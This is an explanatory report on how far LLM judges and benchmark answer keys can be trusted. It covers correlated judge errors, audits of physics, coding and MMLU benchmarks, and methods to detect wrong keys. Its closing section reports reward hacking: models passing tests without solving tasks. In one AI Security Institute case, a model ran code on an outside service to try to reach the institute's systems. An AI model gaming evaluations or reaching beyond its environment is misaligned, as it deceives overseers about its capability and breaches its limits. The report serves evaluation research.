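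If three judges each pass or fail an answer, there are eight possible patterns of verdicts. The shares of these patterns must add up to 100%, so only seven are independent. There are also seven unknowns, namely three sensitivities, three specificities and the share of correct answers.

Step 3 assumes that the judges err independently. If judges 2 and 3 share errors as in the example above, the algorithm will arrive at the same wrong accuracies of 0.75, 0.97 and 0.82, given enough answers. Three independent judges with those accuracies would produce the same marks, so the fit looks perfect. When judge 1 passes an answer that judges 2 and 3 fail, the answer is about 68% likely to be correct, but the algorithm puts the probability at 2%.

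Kohli compared Dawid–Skene with a plain majority vote on the three language sets and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses. The table shows the percentage of items each method got right.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
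| Predicted majority vote if judges erred independently | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

Dawid–Skene never improved on the majority vote by more than a point, and it did worse on MNLI. Using only the best judge was better on three of the four sets, but finding out which judge was best required labels.

### Two judges and two groups of answers

Two judges can be enough to estimate reliability without trusted labels if they mark two groups of answers with different true scores. Hui and Walter proposed this method in 1980 for medical tests. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025) explains that it estimates each test's accuracy and how common the disease is without treating either test as perfect. For benchmarks, the two groups could be answers from a weak model and a strong one.

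| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A passes | 48% | 78% |
| Judge B passes | 31% | 66% |
| Both judges pass | 23.7% | 58.2% |

These six figures are enough to find six unknowns: the two judges' sensitivities and specificities and the two models' true scores. Between the first model and the second, the pass rate rises by 30 points under judge A and 35 under judge B, so the judges' values of J must be in the ratio 6 to 7. The share of answers that both judges pass provides the remaining information. If the judges err independently and do better than chance, only one solution fits. Judge A's sensitivity and specificity are 0.9 and 0.7, judge B's are 0.8 and 0.9, and the models' true scores are 30% and 80%.

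The method also assumes that each judge has the same error rates on both models. Suppose judge A's specificity is lower on the weak model's answers, at 0.6, which is a smaller difference than some that Fiedler measured between two real models. The method then estimates the strong model's true score as 75% instead of 80%, although judge A marked that model's answers exactly as before. The six figures again fit perfectly, so there is no sign of the error.

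The two groups should have very different true scores, because otherwise the calculation divides by a small number. But a judge is more likely to treat two models differently if they differ greatly in ability. Splitting one model's answers by question difficulty avoids comparing two writing styles, but the judge may make more mistakes on the hard questions.

### Estimating judges and rankings together

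Many leaderboards use judges that compare two answers and pick the better one. Leaderboards usually turn these choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each tested model a score s. The probability that model i beats model j is σ(sᵢ − sⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Two models with equal scores each win half the time, and a model whose score is one point higher wins 73% of the time.

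Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a number γ for each judge:

P(judge k prefers model i to model j) = σ(γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ))

When two models' scores differ by one point, a judge with a γ of 2 prefers the better model 88% of the time, while one with a γ of 0.2 does so only 55% of the time. A program finds the scores and γ values that make the observed choices most probable, so judges whose choices fit the overall ranking get more influence on it.

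In simulations with judges of differing quality, the 95% intervals from this model contained the true scores about 95% of the time. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model did worse, and its intervals became less trustworthy as the number of comparisons grew. But the simulated judges behaved exactly as the new model assumes, so this test didn't include shared biases. The researchers also report better agreement with human preferences on real data, but they warn that γ measures a judge's sensitivity relative to the ranking the model learned, not whether the judge is correct. If most judges prefer long answers, the method will rank models partly by length and give a low γ to a judge that ignores length.

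Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, developed a similar method, BT-σ, for ranking texts such as summaries. It uses each judge's stated probability that one text is better than another. Averaging these probabilities would treat all judges as equally reliable, so BT-σ estimates how sharply each judge distinguishes between texts. The estimates matched an independent check of consistency, which measures how often a judge prefers A to B and B to C but C to A. But a judge that always prefers the longer text never produces such a cycle, so passing this check doesn't show that a judge recognizes quality.

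### How often judges share errors

A common way to express the effect of shared errors is the effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, ten judges count as ten. If ρ is 0.5, they count as 1.8, and no number of further judges can bring the total above 2.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this on pairs of responses where the better one was known. One panel had ten judges, five open-weight models with two prompts each. Another had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt.

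| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three frontier models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli, seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three frontier models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Their few errors probably fell on the same hard cases. Using models from different companies didn't help much in this study, since the average correlation among frontier models was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 within Google's Gemini family. In the *SynthAVE* panel, it was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, so using different families helped there but left much of the correlation.

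Mixing strong and weak judges had a larger effect. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, the errors of frontier and open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different companies. A weak judge that makes unusual errors can raise the effective number and still lower the panel's accuracy, so the effective number alone is not a good way to choose judges.

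Shared errors also make margins of error too narrow when researchers count every vote as a separate observation. In one category, Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 response pairs and tested whether the judges significantly preferred the reference answers. In 28% of the samples, the result was significant when they counted all ten votes on each pair separately but not when they counted each pair once. For mathematics, this happened in at most 2% of samples. Counting each pair once corrects the margin of error, but the majority vote can still be wrong.

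Unanimity among judges is weaker evidence that a label is correct than it appears. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, the error rate would have been about 0.02%. People disagree on many items in this set, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, found higher rates when a small language model, Qwen3-8B, answered each medical question eight times.

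| Question set | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| MedQA | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA, the hardest | 79.0% |

These votes all come from one model, so they are more like one physician answering eight times than like the panel of agreeing physicians the paper compares them to. The rates also depend on the model. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, which specializes in medical reasoning, was wrong on 6.2% of its unanimous MedQA answers.

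Different models also make the same mistakes. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, tested three models on multiple-choice questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the answers among questions. Some of this agreement may come from questions with a wrong answer key, where both models answered correctly but were marked wrong.

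*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) has several models solve a problem separately and takes the most common answer. When all the models give the same wrong answer, comparing their answers can't reveal the error, so Liu calls the share of problems where this happens the "shared-error floor". The floor was zero on two sets of competition mathematics problems, where wrong answers usually differ from one another, and 3.0% on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions.

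Judges that mark answers right or wrong have a harder problem, because any two that err on the same answer give the same wrong mark. If four judges are each 80% accurate and err independently, all four are wrong on 0.16% of answers. With an error correlation of 0.2, the figure is 1.8% under Liu's model, about eleven times as high.

### Scoring reliability one answer at a time

Some methods try to find the individual verdicts that are likely to be wrong, so that people can review those first. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, propose a risk score called SCUR for panels that choose between two answers. It combines three warning signs:

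- The panel as a whole doesn't clearly favour either answer.
- Individual judges are unsure, or their confidence doesn't match what the other judges' responses would predict.
- The judges' preferences change when the answers swap places or the marking instructions change.

The calculation uses no trusted labels. For each warning sign, a program ranks the verdict against a set of other verdicts, then combines the rankings into one score.

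To test the method, Ba and colleagues kept the half of the verdicts with the lowest risk scores and checked them against known answers. They also tried a simpler score based only on how close the panel's average preference was to an even split.

| Benchmark | Errors in all verdicts | Safest half by the simpler score | Safest half by SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 22.9% | 19.5% |
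| HaluEval | 19.4% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 7.9% | 6.2% |

Most of the benefit came from setting aside verdicts on which the panel was divided or unsure, and the simpler score does this too. SCUR's additional value is clearest when the judges agree. In one Chatbot Arena case, all the judges chose the wrong answer, but their preferences depended so heavily on the order of the answers that the risk score was 0.97 out of 1. Ba and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, particularly when judges share biases. If every judge confidently prefers the same wrong answer, in either order and under every set of instructions, all three warning signs are absent.

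Wang and colleagues looked for evidence outside the votes. When their medical model gave the same answer eight times, they had it search for documents that contradicted the answer, then asked it again with those documents in view. Across three question sets, the majority answer changed in 14% to 27% of cases where it had been wrong and in 3% to 6% of cases where it had been right. The test therefore works to some extent, but most wrong answers did not change. The researchers combined it with a check on whether the eight explanations supported each other. They could then accept 55% of the unanimous MedQA answers with an error rate of 9.0%, compared with 13.4% for all unanimous answers, but they needed labelled answers to set the cut-off.

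### What modelling shared errors can repair

A larger panel may reveal that some judges share errors and others don't. Suppose a fourth judge, with an accuracy of 0.8 and independent errors, joins the three in the earlier example. There are three ways to divide four judges into two pairs. If all four err independently, multiplying the two pairs' values of 2 × agreement − 1 gives the same product for all three divisions.

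| Pairs | Product |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2, 3 and 4 | 0.48 × 0.24 = 0.115 |
| 1 and 3, 2 and 4 | 0.32 × 0.36 = 0.115 |
| 1 and 4, 2 and 3 | 0.48 × 0.60 = 0.288 |

The last product is too high, so at least one of its pairs must share errors. The marks fit equally well if that pair is judges 2 and 3, which would make judge 1 the best of the four, or judges 1 and 4, which would make judge 2 the best. A fifth judge with independent errors would distinguish the two cases.

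Medical statisticians have developed latent class models that include such dependence when there are three or more tests. One of them, the latent trait model, allows for a hidden feature of each patient that affects several tests. In benchmarks, that feature might be an answer's length or difficulty. These models have more unknowns, so they need more judges or further assumptions about which judges share errors and how. Kohli cites CARE, a method for LLM panels that models hidden influences on the judges and reduced errors by up to 25% in its developers' tests. But Kohli doubts that it can help much when judges share errors almost as widely across model families as within them.

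Knowing how judges' errors correlate doesn't guarantee a better verdict either. Kohli used trusted labels to give less weight to judges with overlapping errors. On RewardBench, this weighting closed 21% of the gap between the majority vote and the accuracy predicted for independent judges, but on AlphaNLI it did worse than a plain majority vote. Hossain and colleagues found that the best way to combine votes depends on whether most judges share the errors or only a small group does. Their program, which uses 100 labelled examples to choose a method, chose the plain majority vote on each of eight collections of factual claims.

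No statistical model can use the marks alone to detect an error that all the judges share. If they all accept a wrong answer because it sounds authoritative, they mark it just as they would a correct answer. On MNLI, all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though not always with the same wrong label. A tenth judge would help with such items only if it got some of them right, and even then its disagreement with the other nine would make it look unreliable.

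Some trusted labels are therefore necessary, and they must include answers on which the judges agree. Sending only disagreements to experts would catch most of the mistakes in Kohli's MNLI panel, but it would miss the 29 unanimous errors and leave the impression that unanimous verdicts are always right. If experts instead checked a random 100 of the 319 unanimous items, they would find about nine errors, enough to show that unanimous verdicts can be wrong and to estimate roughly how often.

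## Faulty questions, answer keys and tests

Experts who check a judge's verdicts sometimes find that the judge applied the answer key correctly but the key was wrong. A better judge can't fix this, so someone has to check the questions, the keys and, for programming tasks, the software tests. People who do this usually start with the model answers marked wrong, which limits what they can find.

### The physics audit

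Ansari and colleagues recruited physics faculty and graduate researchers to audit six benchmarks. One was HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts. On this benchmark and three others, the audit worked as follows:

1. GPT-5.6-Sol answered 502 text-only questions. It had up to five attempts at each question on HLE-Physics and PHYBench, and one attempt on PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics.
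2. The original evaluators accepted an answer to 252 questions and rejected every attempt at the other 250.
3. Physics PhD students reviewed the 250 rejections and blamed each on the benchmark, the grader or the model.
4. The researchers dropped the questions with benchmark errors and tested the models on the rest, with an LLM judge as the evaluator.

| | Rejected | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
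|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

The model was at fault in only 5% of the rejections. Grader errors were the most common cause on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, where rule-based programs compare formulas. On HLE-Physics, the problem was the questions and answer keys. One question asks for the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is an angle between stars. The key gives −√2, which is impossible because neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative. The question's author derived the right expression but made an arithmetic error in the last step. The correct value is 2 − √2, which was the model's answer. A PRISM-Physics question asks for an electron's time of flight without giving any distances or timings. GPT-5.6-Sol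 answered that the information was insufficient, but the key gives 33 nanoseconds.

After the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol's average on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% of 202 questions (about 95 correct answers) to 78.7% of 116 questions (about 91). The percentage rose even though the model got slightly fewer answers right, because the researchers removed 86 questions that it had almost always failed.

That is the right thing to do with defective questions, but the reviewers often disagreed about which ones were defective. Two reviewers labelled 196 of the 250 rejections, and they gave different labels to 56 (29%), which a third reviewer then settled. In 34 of these disputes, one reviewer blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the grader, so neither blamed the model. In the other 22, one of the two blamed the model, and 13 of these disputes concerned HLE-Physics. If the third reviewer had blamed the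 model in all 13, and it had failed those questions again, its corrected score would have been about 71%. The reviewers also saw the model's response and an AI-generated preliminary review, which may have pushed both towards the same label.

### The two benchmarks with repairs

Experts reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, whether or not the model had answered them correctly. They found defects in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. This is better evidence than the HLE-Physics result because the experts kept almost all the questions and the evaluation procedure stayed the same.

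CritPt, a set of research-level challenges, had the largest rise among the three expert-written benchmarks. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 32.3% on 70 challenges when the analytics firm Artificial Analysis tested it. It scored 87.5% on the 54 that remained after experts had reviewed 56. Repairs explain little of this rise, because the model scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges in their original wording under Ansari and colleagues' own evaluation procedure. The official solutions aren't public, so the reviewers wrote their own and could use AI tools to do so. Most of the rise therefore depends on the reviewers' solutions and grading being better than the official ones, and outsiders can't check whether they are. Ansari and colleagues note that Anthropic separately obtained corrections to 31 of the problem statements and that its Fable 5.1 model scored 88.4% on the corrected set. This supports their result,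 although the model, the questions and the judge were different.

### Auditing only the failures

An audit of rejected answers can raise a score but can't lower it, because it can't find wrong answers that the evaluator accepted.

Re-marking only the answers that a judge fails can make a score less accurate. The judge in the running example has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Out of 1,000 answers with a true score of 66.7%, it passes 700, of which 100 are wrong, and fails 300, of which 67 are correct. Experts who re-mark only the 300 fails will find the 67 correct answers and raise the score from 70% to 76.7%, which increases the overestimate from 3.3 to 10 percentage points.

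To avoid this, the experts also need to check a random sample of the accepted answers. If s is the observed score, w the share of accepted answers that are wrong and c the share of rejected answers that are correct, then

true score = s(1 − w) + (1 − s)c

The experts would find about 14 wrong answers in 100 randomly chosen passes. The estimate is then 0.70 × 0.86 + 0.30 × 0.22, or about 67%, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

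Nananukul and Kejriwal ran a check of this kind in their audit of medical questions. The questions they gave the auditing model included 107 that all twelve tested models had missed and 60 drawn at random from those that all twelve had solved. The auditing model wasn't told which were which. After a second reviewer had tried to defend each key, 65 of the 107 keys and none of the 60 were still suspect. Finding none in 60 is compatible with up to about 5% of keys being suspect among the questions that all twelve models solved. The result also depends on a model's judgment, so it can't rule out wrong keys that match errors AI models generally make.

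Nobody reviewed the HLE-Physics questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had passed, but the full review of CMT-Benchmark suggests what such a review might find. Before the repairs, the model had solved 36 of the 50 questions at least once in four attempts. Since 30 questions were defective and the model had never solved 14, at least 16 of the 36 it had solved were defective. Many of these passes may have been fair, because a model that correctly guesses an unstated convention gives the intended answer, even if another is equally defensible. But if one in ten of the model's accepted answers on the 116 remaining HLE-Physics questions were wrong, its score on those questions would be about 71% instead of 79%.

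Choosing questions to audit by GPT-5.6-Sol's failures also favours that model, because defective questions it passed stayed in the set, where they could still count against other models. Before the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47.3% on HLE-Physics and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 47.0%. Afterwards they scored 78.7% and 75.7%. When the defective questions were dropped, GPT-5.6-Sol's total fell by about 4 correct answers, while the totals for Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each fell by more than 7. This is consistent with those two having earned more marks on the dropped questions, though chance differences between the two rounds of testing may explain part of the gap.

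### Software tests and two teams of reviewers

Programming benchmarks use software tests as the answer key. A model changes the code of a real project, and the change counts as correct if it passes tests hidden from the model. OpenAI has audited two such benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and its intended replacement, SWE-bench Pro.

The audit of SWE-bench Verified, published in February 2026, covered 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of these tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. That is 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The full share could be higher because the audit did not examine the other 362 tasks.

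The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-bench Pro. An automated tool first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. In one review, AI agents examined each flagged task and a human researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of all public tasks) to be flawed. In the other, five experienced software developers separately evaluated the same 286 tasks and judged 249 (34.1%) to be flawed. The two reviews agreed on 74% of cases.

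If "agreed" means that both reviews gave the same verdict on whether a task was flawed, one can roughly reconstruct the overlap:

| | Developers: flawed | Developers: sound |
|---|---|---|
| Agents and researcher: flawed | 187 | 13 |
| Agents and researcher: sound | 62 | 24 |

The teams' 74% agreement is weaker than it looks. Both called most of the 286 tasks flawed, so chance alone would produce 65% agreement, and Cohen's kappa is only about 0.26. The share of all 731 tasks counted as flawed is 26% if both teams must call a task flawed and 36% if one is enough. Neither team looked closely at the 445 tasks that the automated tool had passed, so any flaws there would raise these shares.

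OpenAI sorted the faults into four types. Three of these lower scores. Some tests are too strict and reject solutions that work, some tasks have requirements that appear only in the hidden tests, and some descriptions are misleading. In one task, the description asks for a single space but the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. The fourth type raises scores, because the tests are too shallow and pass incomplete solutions. Knowing that 30% of the tasks are flawed is therefore not enough to tell whether a score is too high or too low.

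### Bounds from the share of broken tasks

It is still possible to calculate limits. The best models scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. Suppose that 30 of every 100 tasks are broken and the tests mark the other 70 correctly. At worst, the model passed all 30 broken tasks, which leaves 50.3 passes on 70 sound tasks, or 72%. At best, it passed all 70 sound tasks. Its score on the sound tasks is therefore between about 72% and 100%. For an observed score s and a broken share b,

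lowest score on sound tasks = (s − b)/(1 − b)

highest score on sound tasks = s/(1 − b)

with limits of 0% and 100%. The Decoder reports that the top score was 23.3% only eight months earlier, so one can compare the two under each team's count.

| Broken tasks | Sound-task score if the observed score is 23.3% | Sound-task score if the observed score is 80.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 27.4% | 0% to 32% | 73% to 100% |
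| 30% | 0% to 33% | 72% to 100% |
| 34.1% | 0% to 35% | 70% to 100% |

The teams' disagreement moves the limits by only about three points. In every row, the later range is far above the earlier one. If 30% of tasks are broken, the top score on sound tasks rose by at least 39 points, assuming the models earned their passes and didn't copy existing solutions. Bad tests can't explain this progress, even though a quarter to a third of the tasks are flawed.

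Broken tasks can explain any lead smaller than their share of the benchmark. If one model scores 80% and another 75%, the second could be better on the sound tasks, since the first might owe its lead to lucky guesses about hidden requirements in the broken ones. Anyone with the results for each task can settle this by counting only the sound ones. The bounds are for readers who know only the total score and roughly how many tasks are broken, which is often all that a release announcement and an audit provide.

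The calculation also suggests that some broken tasks can evidently be passed. A model that passes all 70 sound tasks still needs 10.3 more passes to reach 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. The tests may have been shallow, or the model may have guessed what they required or seen the solution before.

### When every model contradicts the key

Reviewing thousands of answer keys by hand is expensive, so researchers look for signs that a key needs checking. A simple sign is that every model tested gives the same answer, and that answer differs from the key.

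Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used agreement among models to look for errors in the answer key of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They gave 5,406 questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same option and the key listed a different one. Researchers could settle 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in all of them. The models' answer was right in 61. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts preferred a third option for the other.

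One of the disputed questions is about what happens to US net exports and gross domestic product when someone buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct, because the purchase raises consumption by the same amount that it lowers net exports.

The signal was very precise, but it missed most of the errors. Experts had already corrected 85 of the keys in an earlier project, MMLU-Redux, and the twelve models unanimously contradicted only 34 of those, so relying on unanimity would have left the other 51 in place. Yue and Vance found 29 wrong keys that MMLU-Redux had not accounted for, bringing the total to 114, or 2.1% of the questions.

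The 61 wrongly failed answers lower every model's score by the same 1.1 points. Errors in the answer key therefore account for about a ninth of the recorded mistakes of a model with an observed score of 90%, and for a larger share at higher scores.

The more often models share a mistake, the weaker a unanimous contradiction is as evidence of a wrong key. At MMLU's error rate, about 200 of every 10,000 keys are wrong, and at the rate Yue and Vance found, the models would unanimously contradict 80 of them. On questions with a correct key, the models unanimously chose a wrong answer at most about 0.1% of the time, which would add about 10 contradictions. Roughly nine in ten unanimous contradictions on MMLU would therefore indicate a wrong key, even if all six unsettled keys are correct. On a harder test with the same rate of wrong keys, where the models shared a mistake on 5% of the correctly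 keyed questions, there would be 490 false alarms, and only about one contradiction in seven would indicate a wrong key.

Evidence from harder questions fits this. Liu examined six cases in which four models agreed on an answer to a graduate science question and the program marked it wrong. Two were grading faults. In one, the program marked "1, 2, and 4" wrong because the key had "1, 2, 4". In the other four cases, the models had all made the same mistake. In one case, they attributed an absorption line in light from a distant source to hydrogen, when the expected answer was the cold gas between the stars.

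*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) goes further and claims that when seven runs agree on an option other than the key's, this "is not evidence of a label error", though it warrants a review. That is too strong as a general claim, given what happened on MMLU. Agreement is evidence, and its strength depends on the difficulty of the questions and the number and variety of the models. Degtiarev and colleagues found that models unanimously contradicted the key on 134 of 1,500 questions about images (8.9%), but they used only three models and had only two usable answers on 17 of the questions. They treat the 134 as candidates for review and publish them with each model's vote, which is sensible with so few models.

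### Wrong keys on which models disagree

Models didn't answer unanimously on most MMLU questions with wrong keys, but the pattern of their answers may still reveal the error. On a sound question, strong models match the key more often than weak ones. If the key is wrong, weak models may match it more often, because they choose the same wrong option as the key's author and strong models don't.

Land and Bikel look for this reversal with item response theory, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question from the same table of results. Their formula for the chance that a model with ability θ matches the key is

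P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry model. The value b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates models near that difficulty. A very weak model matches the key with probability c, and a very strong one with probability d. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the ability of 114 models, using only questions on which better models generally do better.
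2. For each question, fit the curve twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0.
3. Flag the question if the second curve fits better, and rank the flagged questions by how much better it fits.

A sufficiently strong model always matches the key when d is 1, however hard the question, and never matches it when d is 0. The method can therefore tell hard questions from wrong keys, even if the same share of models match the key on both.

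The method flagged 874 of about 21,000 questions on seven benchmarks. Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. In the top 200, excluding questions with no single best answer, 95% had a wrong key. A much simpler method, which counts how many of the ten strongest models give a different answer from the key, reached 91.5%, a difference of seven questions. The more elaborate method has a clearer advantage over the whole ranking.

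These percentages have a serious weakness, because GPT-5.4 determined which keys were wrong, based on the judgments of several strong models. The method flags a question when strong models contradict its key, and the check also relies on strong models, so an error they all share would produce a false alarm and then confirm it. Land and Bikel didn't trust this procedure for the expert-written questions in GPQA Diamond, and counted all of its keys as correct.

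Manual inspection of flagged questions showed that many errors came from mechanical rules for building benchmarks. One reference answer says that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in business meetings, and an older automatic judge seems to have preferred it for its length. In other cases, the two answers were equally good. For one geometry problem, the "better" and "worse" answers both gave 37 degrees and differed only in style.

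Wrong keys can also make models look better than they are. The models that Land and Bikel tested included a group trained to score other models' answers. One of these matched 78% of the apparently wrong labels, while its peers matched 38%. Each match was marked correct, so an audit of the model's failures would have missed them all.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* assumes that a benchmark measures one underlying ability, and uses three statistics to flag questions on which the results don't fit that assumption. Human experts reviewed flagged questions from nine benchmarks and found that up to 84% were flawed. This figure can't be compared directly with Land and Bikel's 95%, because the benchmarks and cut-offs were different. The underlying data, available from Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs*, cover 180 models and 21,905 questions. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic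 Bugs’* (2025) reports serious flaws in 5% of "thousands of benchmarks", which presumably means thousands of questions.

The assumption of a single ability can fail. If a benchmark consists mostly of mathematics with a few chemistry questions, and the best mathematicians among the models are mediocre chemists, a sound chemistry question may look defective. These methods also can't assess questions that all models answer the same way. Land and Bikel had to set aside 1,685 such questions before fitting their curves. The unanimous contradictions that Yue and Vance examined are cases of this kind, so a maintainer should use both methods.

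Other signals are much less precise. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compared several automatic signals with expert labels for 373 MMLU questions, nine of which were flawed. One combination of signals flagged 11 questions, including four of the nine flawed ones. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) looked for repeated exam questions with conflicting answer keys. Its program found 27 conflicts, but 14 involved questions that referred to different pictures, and nine were only differences in spacing or punctuation.

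| Signal | Questions or groups flagged | Confirmed as faulty |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 models contradict the key | 69 | 63, with 6 unresolved |
| Stronger models match the key less often, top 200 | 200 | 190, according to an AI model |
| Combined signals in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* | 11 | 4 |
| Conflicting keys for repeated questions | 27 | 2 |

A low success rate is tolerable if an expert can review a question in a few minutes, since checking 27 conflicts to find two real errors still takes far less time than checking the whole exam. A more serious problem is that these methods miss some wrong keys, and estimating how many remain requires experts to review a random sample of the unflagged questions.

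### Repair, exclude, bound or retire

The easiest fault to fix is a wrong answer key for a question that has a clear right answer. The maintainer corrects the key and re-marks every model's stored answers, without running the models again. In the example with the stars, changing the key from −√2 to 2 − √2 is enough.

A question with a missing assumption takes more work to repair, because the models have to answer the new version. One CritPt challenge asks for an energy without saying which of two common spin conventions to use, and the results differ by a factor of four. The expert who repaired it wrote out the full formula. Such a repair can also make a question easier, if finding the right assumption was part of the task. Ansari and colleagues say that their repairs didn't simplify the intended physics, but acknowledge that this involved judgment and that scores from before and after the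 repairs may not be strictly comparable.

Repairing faulty questions, unlike dropping them, keeps the subject matter intact. Hard questions are probably more likely to be defective, since fewer people can check them, so dropping defective questions may leave an easier test. GPT-5.6-Sol's 78.7% on 116 HLE-Physics questions is therefore not an estimate of its score on all 202 after repair. FutureHouse, a research organisation, concluded in 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were likely wrong, and Ansari and colleagues note that a revised version called HLE-Verified also produced substantially higher scores.

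Reviewers should exclude a question when it has no defensible repair, as with the electron whose flight time nobody could calculate. They should decide on exclusions without seeing which models passed, and drop the same questions for every model, to avoid favouring any of them. Their review should also include questions that the models passed. Publishing scores on both the full and reduced sets shows readers how much of a rise comes from the smaller denominator.

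Bounds are useful when people know roughly how many tasks are broken but can't tell which, or when they have only a total score. The bounds are valid but wide, and they narrow only if someone finds out how the model did on the broken tasks.

Whether to retire a benchmark depends on how high models score as well as on its faults. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 23.3% still fails at least two-thirds of the sound tasks, so the benchmark has plenty of room to measure improvement. A model that scores above 70% may have solved every sound task, and further gains may only mean that it is better at satisfying bad tests. The top score on SWE-bench Pro passed 70% well before it reached 80.3%, so OpenAI had good reason to withdraw its endorsement.

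OpenAI didn't recommend a specific replacement but called for new benchmarks built by experienced developers. The delay in replacing the benchmark matters because results from such tests feed into decisions about releasing models, including OpenAI's own safety assessments, according to The Decoder. Overly strict tests are the more dangerous fault in a safety assessment because they make a model look less capable than it is.

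## When models exploit the evaluator

A wrong answer key has the same effect on every model that gives the same answer. But an AI agent that can run programs and search the web may also find a way to pass a test without doing the task, which researchers call cheating or reward hacking. How often the evaluator errs then depends on how hard the model looks for shortcuts and how good it is at finding them.

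### Errors that depend on the model

Suppose a set of software tests accepts every working program and rejects 95% of broken ones. A model that solves 50 of 100 tasks scores 52.5%, and the Rogan–Gladen correction turns that back into 50%. A newer model also solves 50 tasks, but on 20 of the other 50 it finds a way to pass without solving them, so it scores 71.5%. The tests reject only 57% of this model's broken programs, so correcting its score with the 95% measured on the older model gives 70%, even though it solved only 50% of the tasks.

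A model has the strongest incentive to exploit an evaluator on tasks it can't do, because an exploit gains it nothing on tasks it would have passed anyway. The tasks it can't do are also the ones that determine the evaluator's specificity. The most persistent case in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, fits this pattern. A misconfiguration had made one task impossible, and the model went as far as running code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems.

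Training can teach a model to exploit a test without anyone intending it, because the training rewards whatever passes. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI company Poolside, describes a training run whose score on SWE-bench Pro rose 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard. The team became suspicious because scores on other benchmarks didn't jump, and they traced the rise to a flaw in the test environment.

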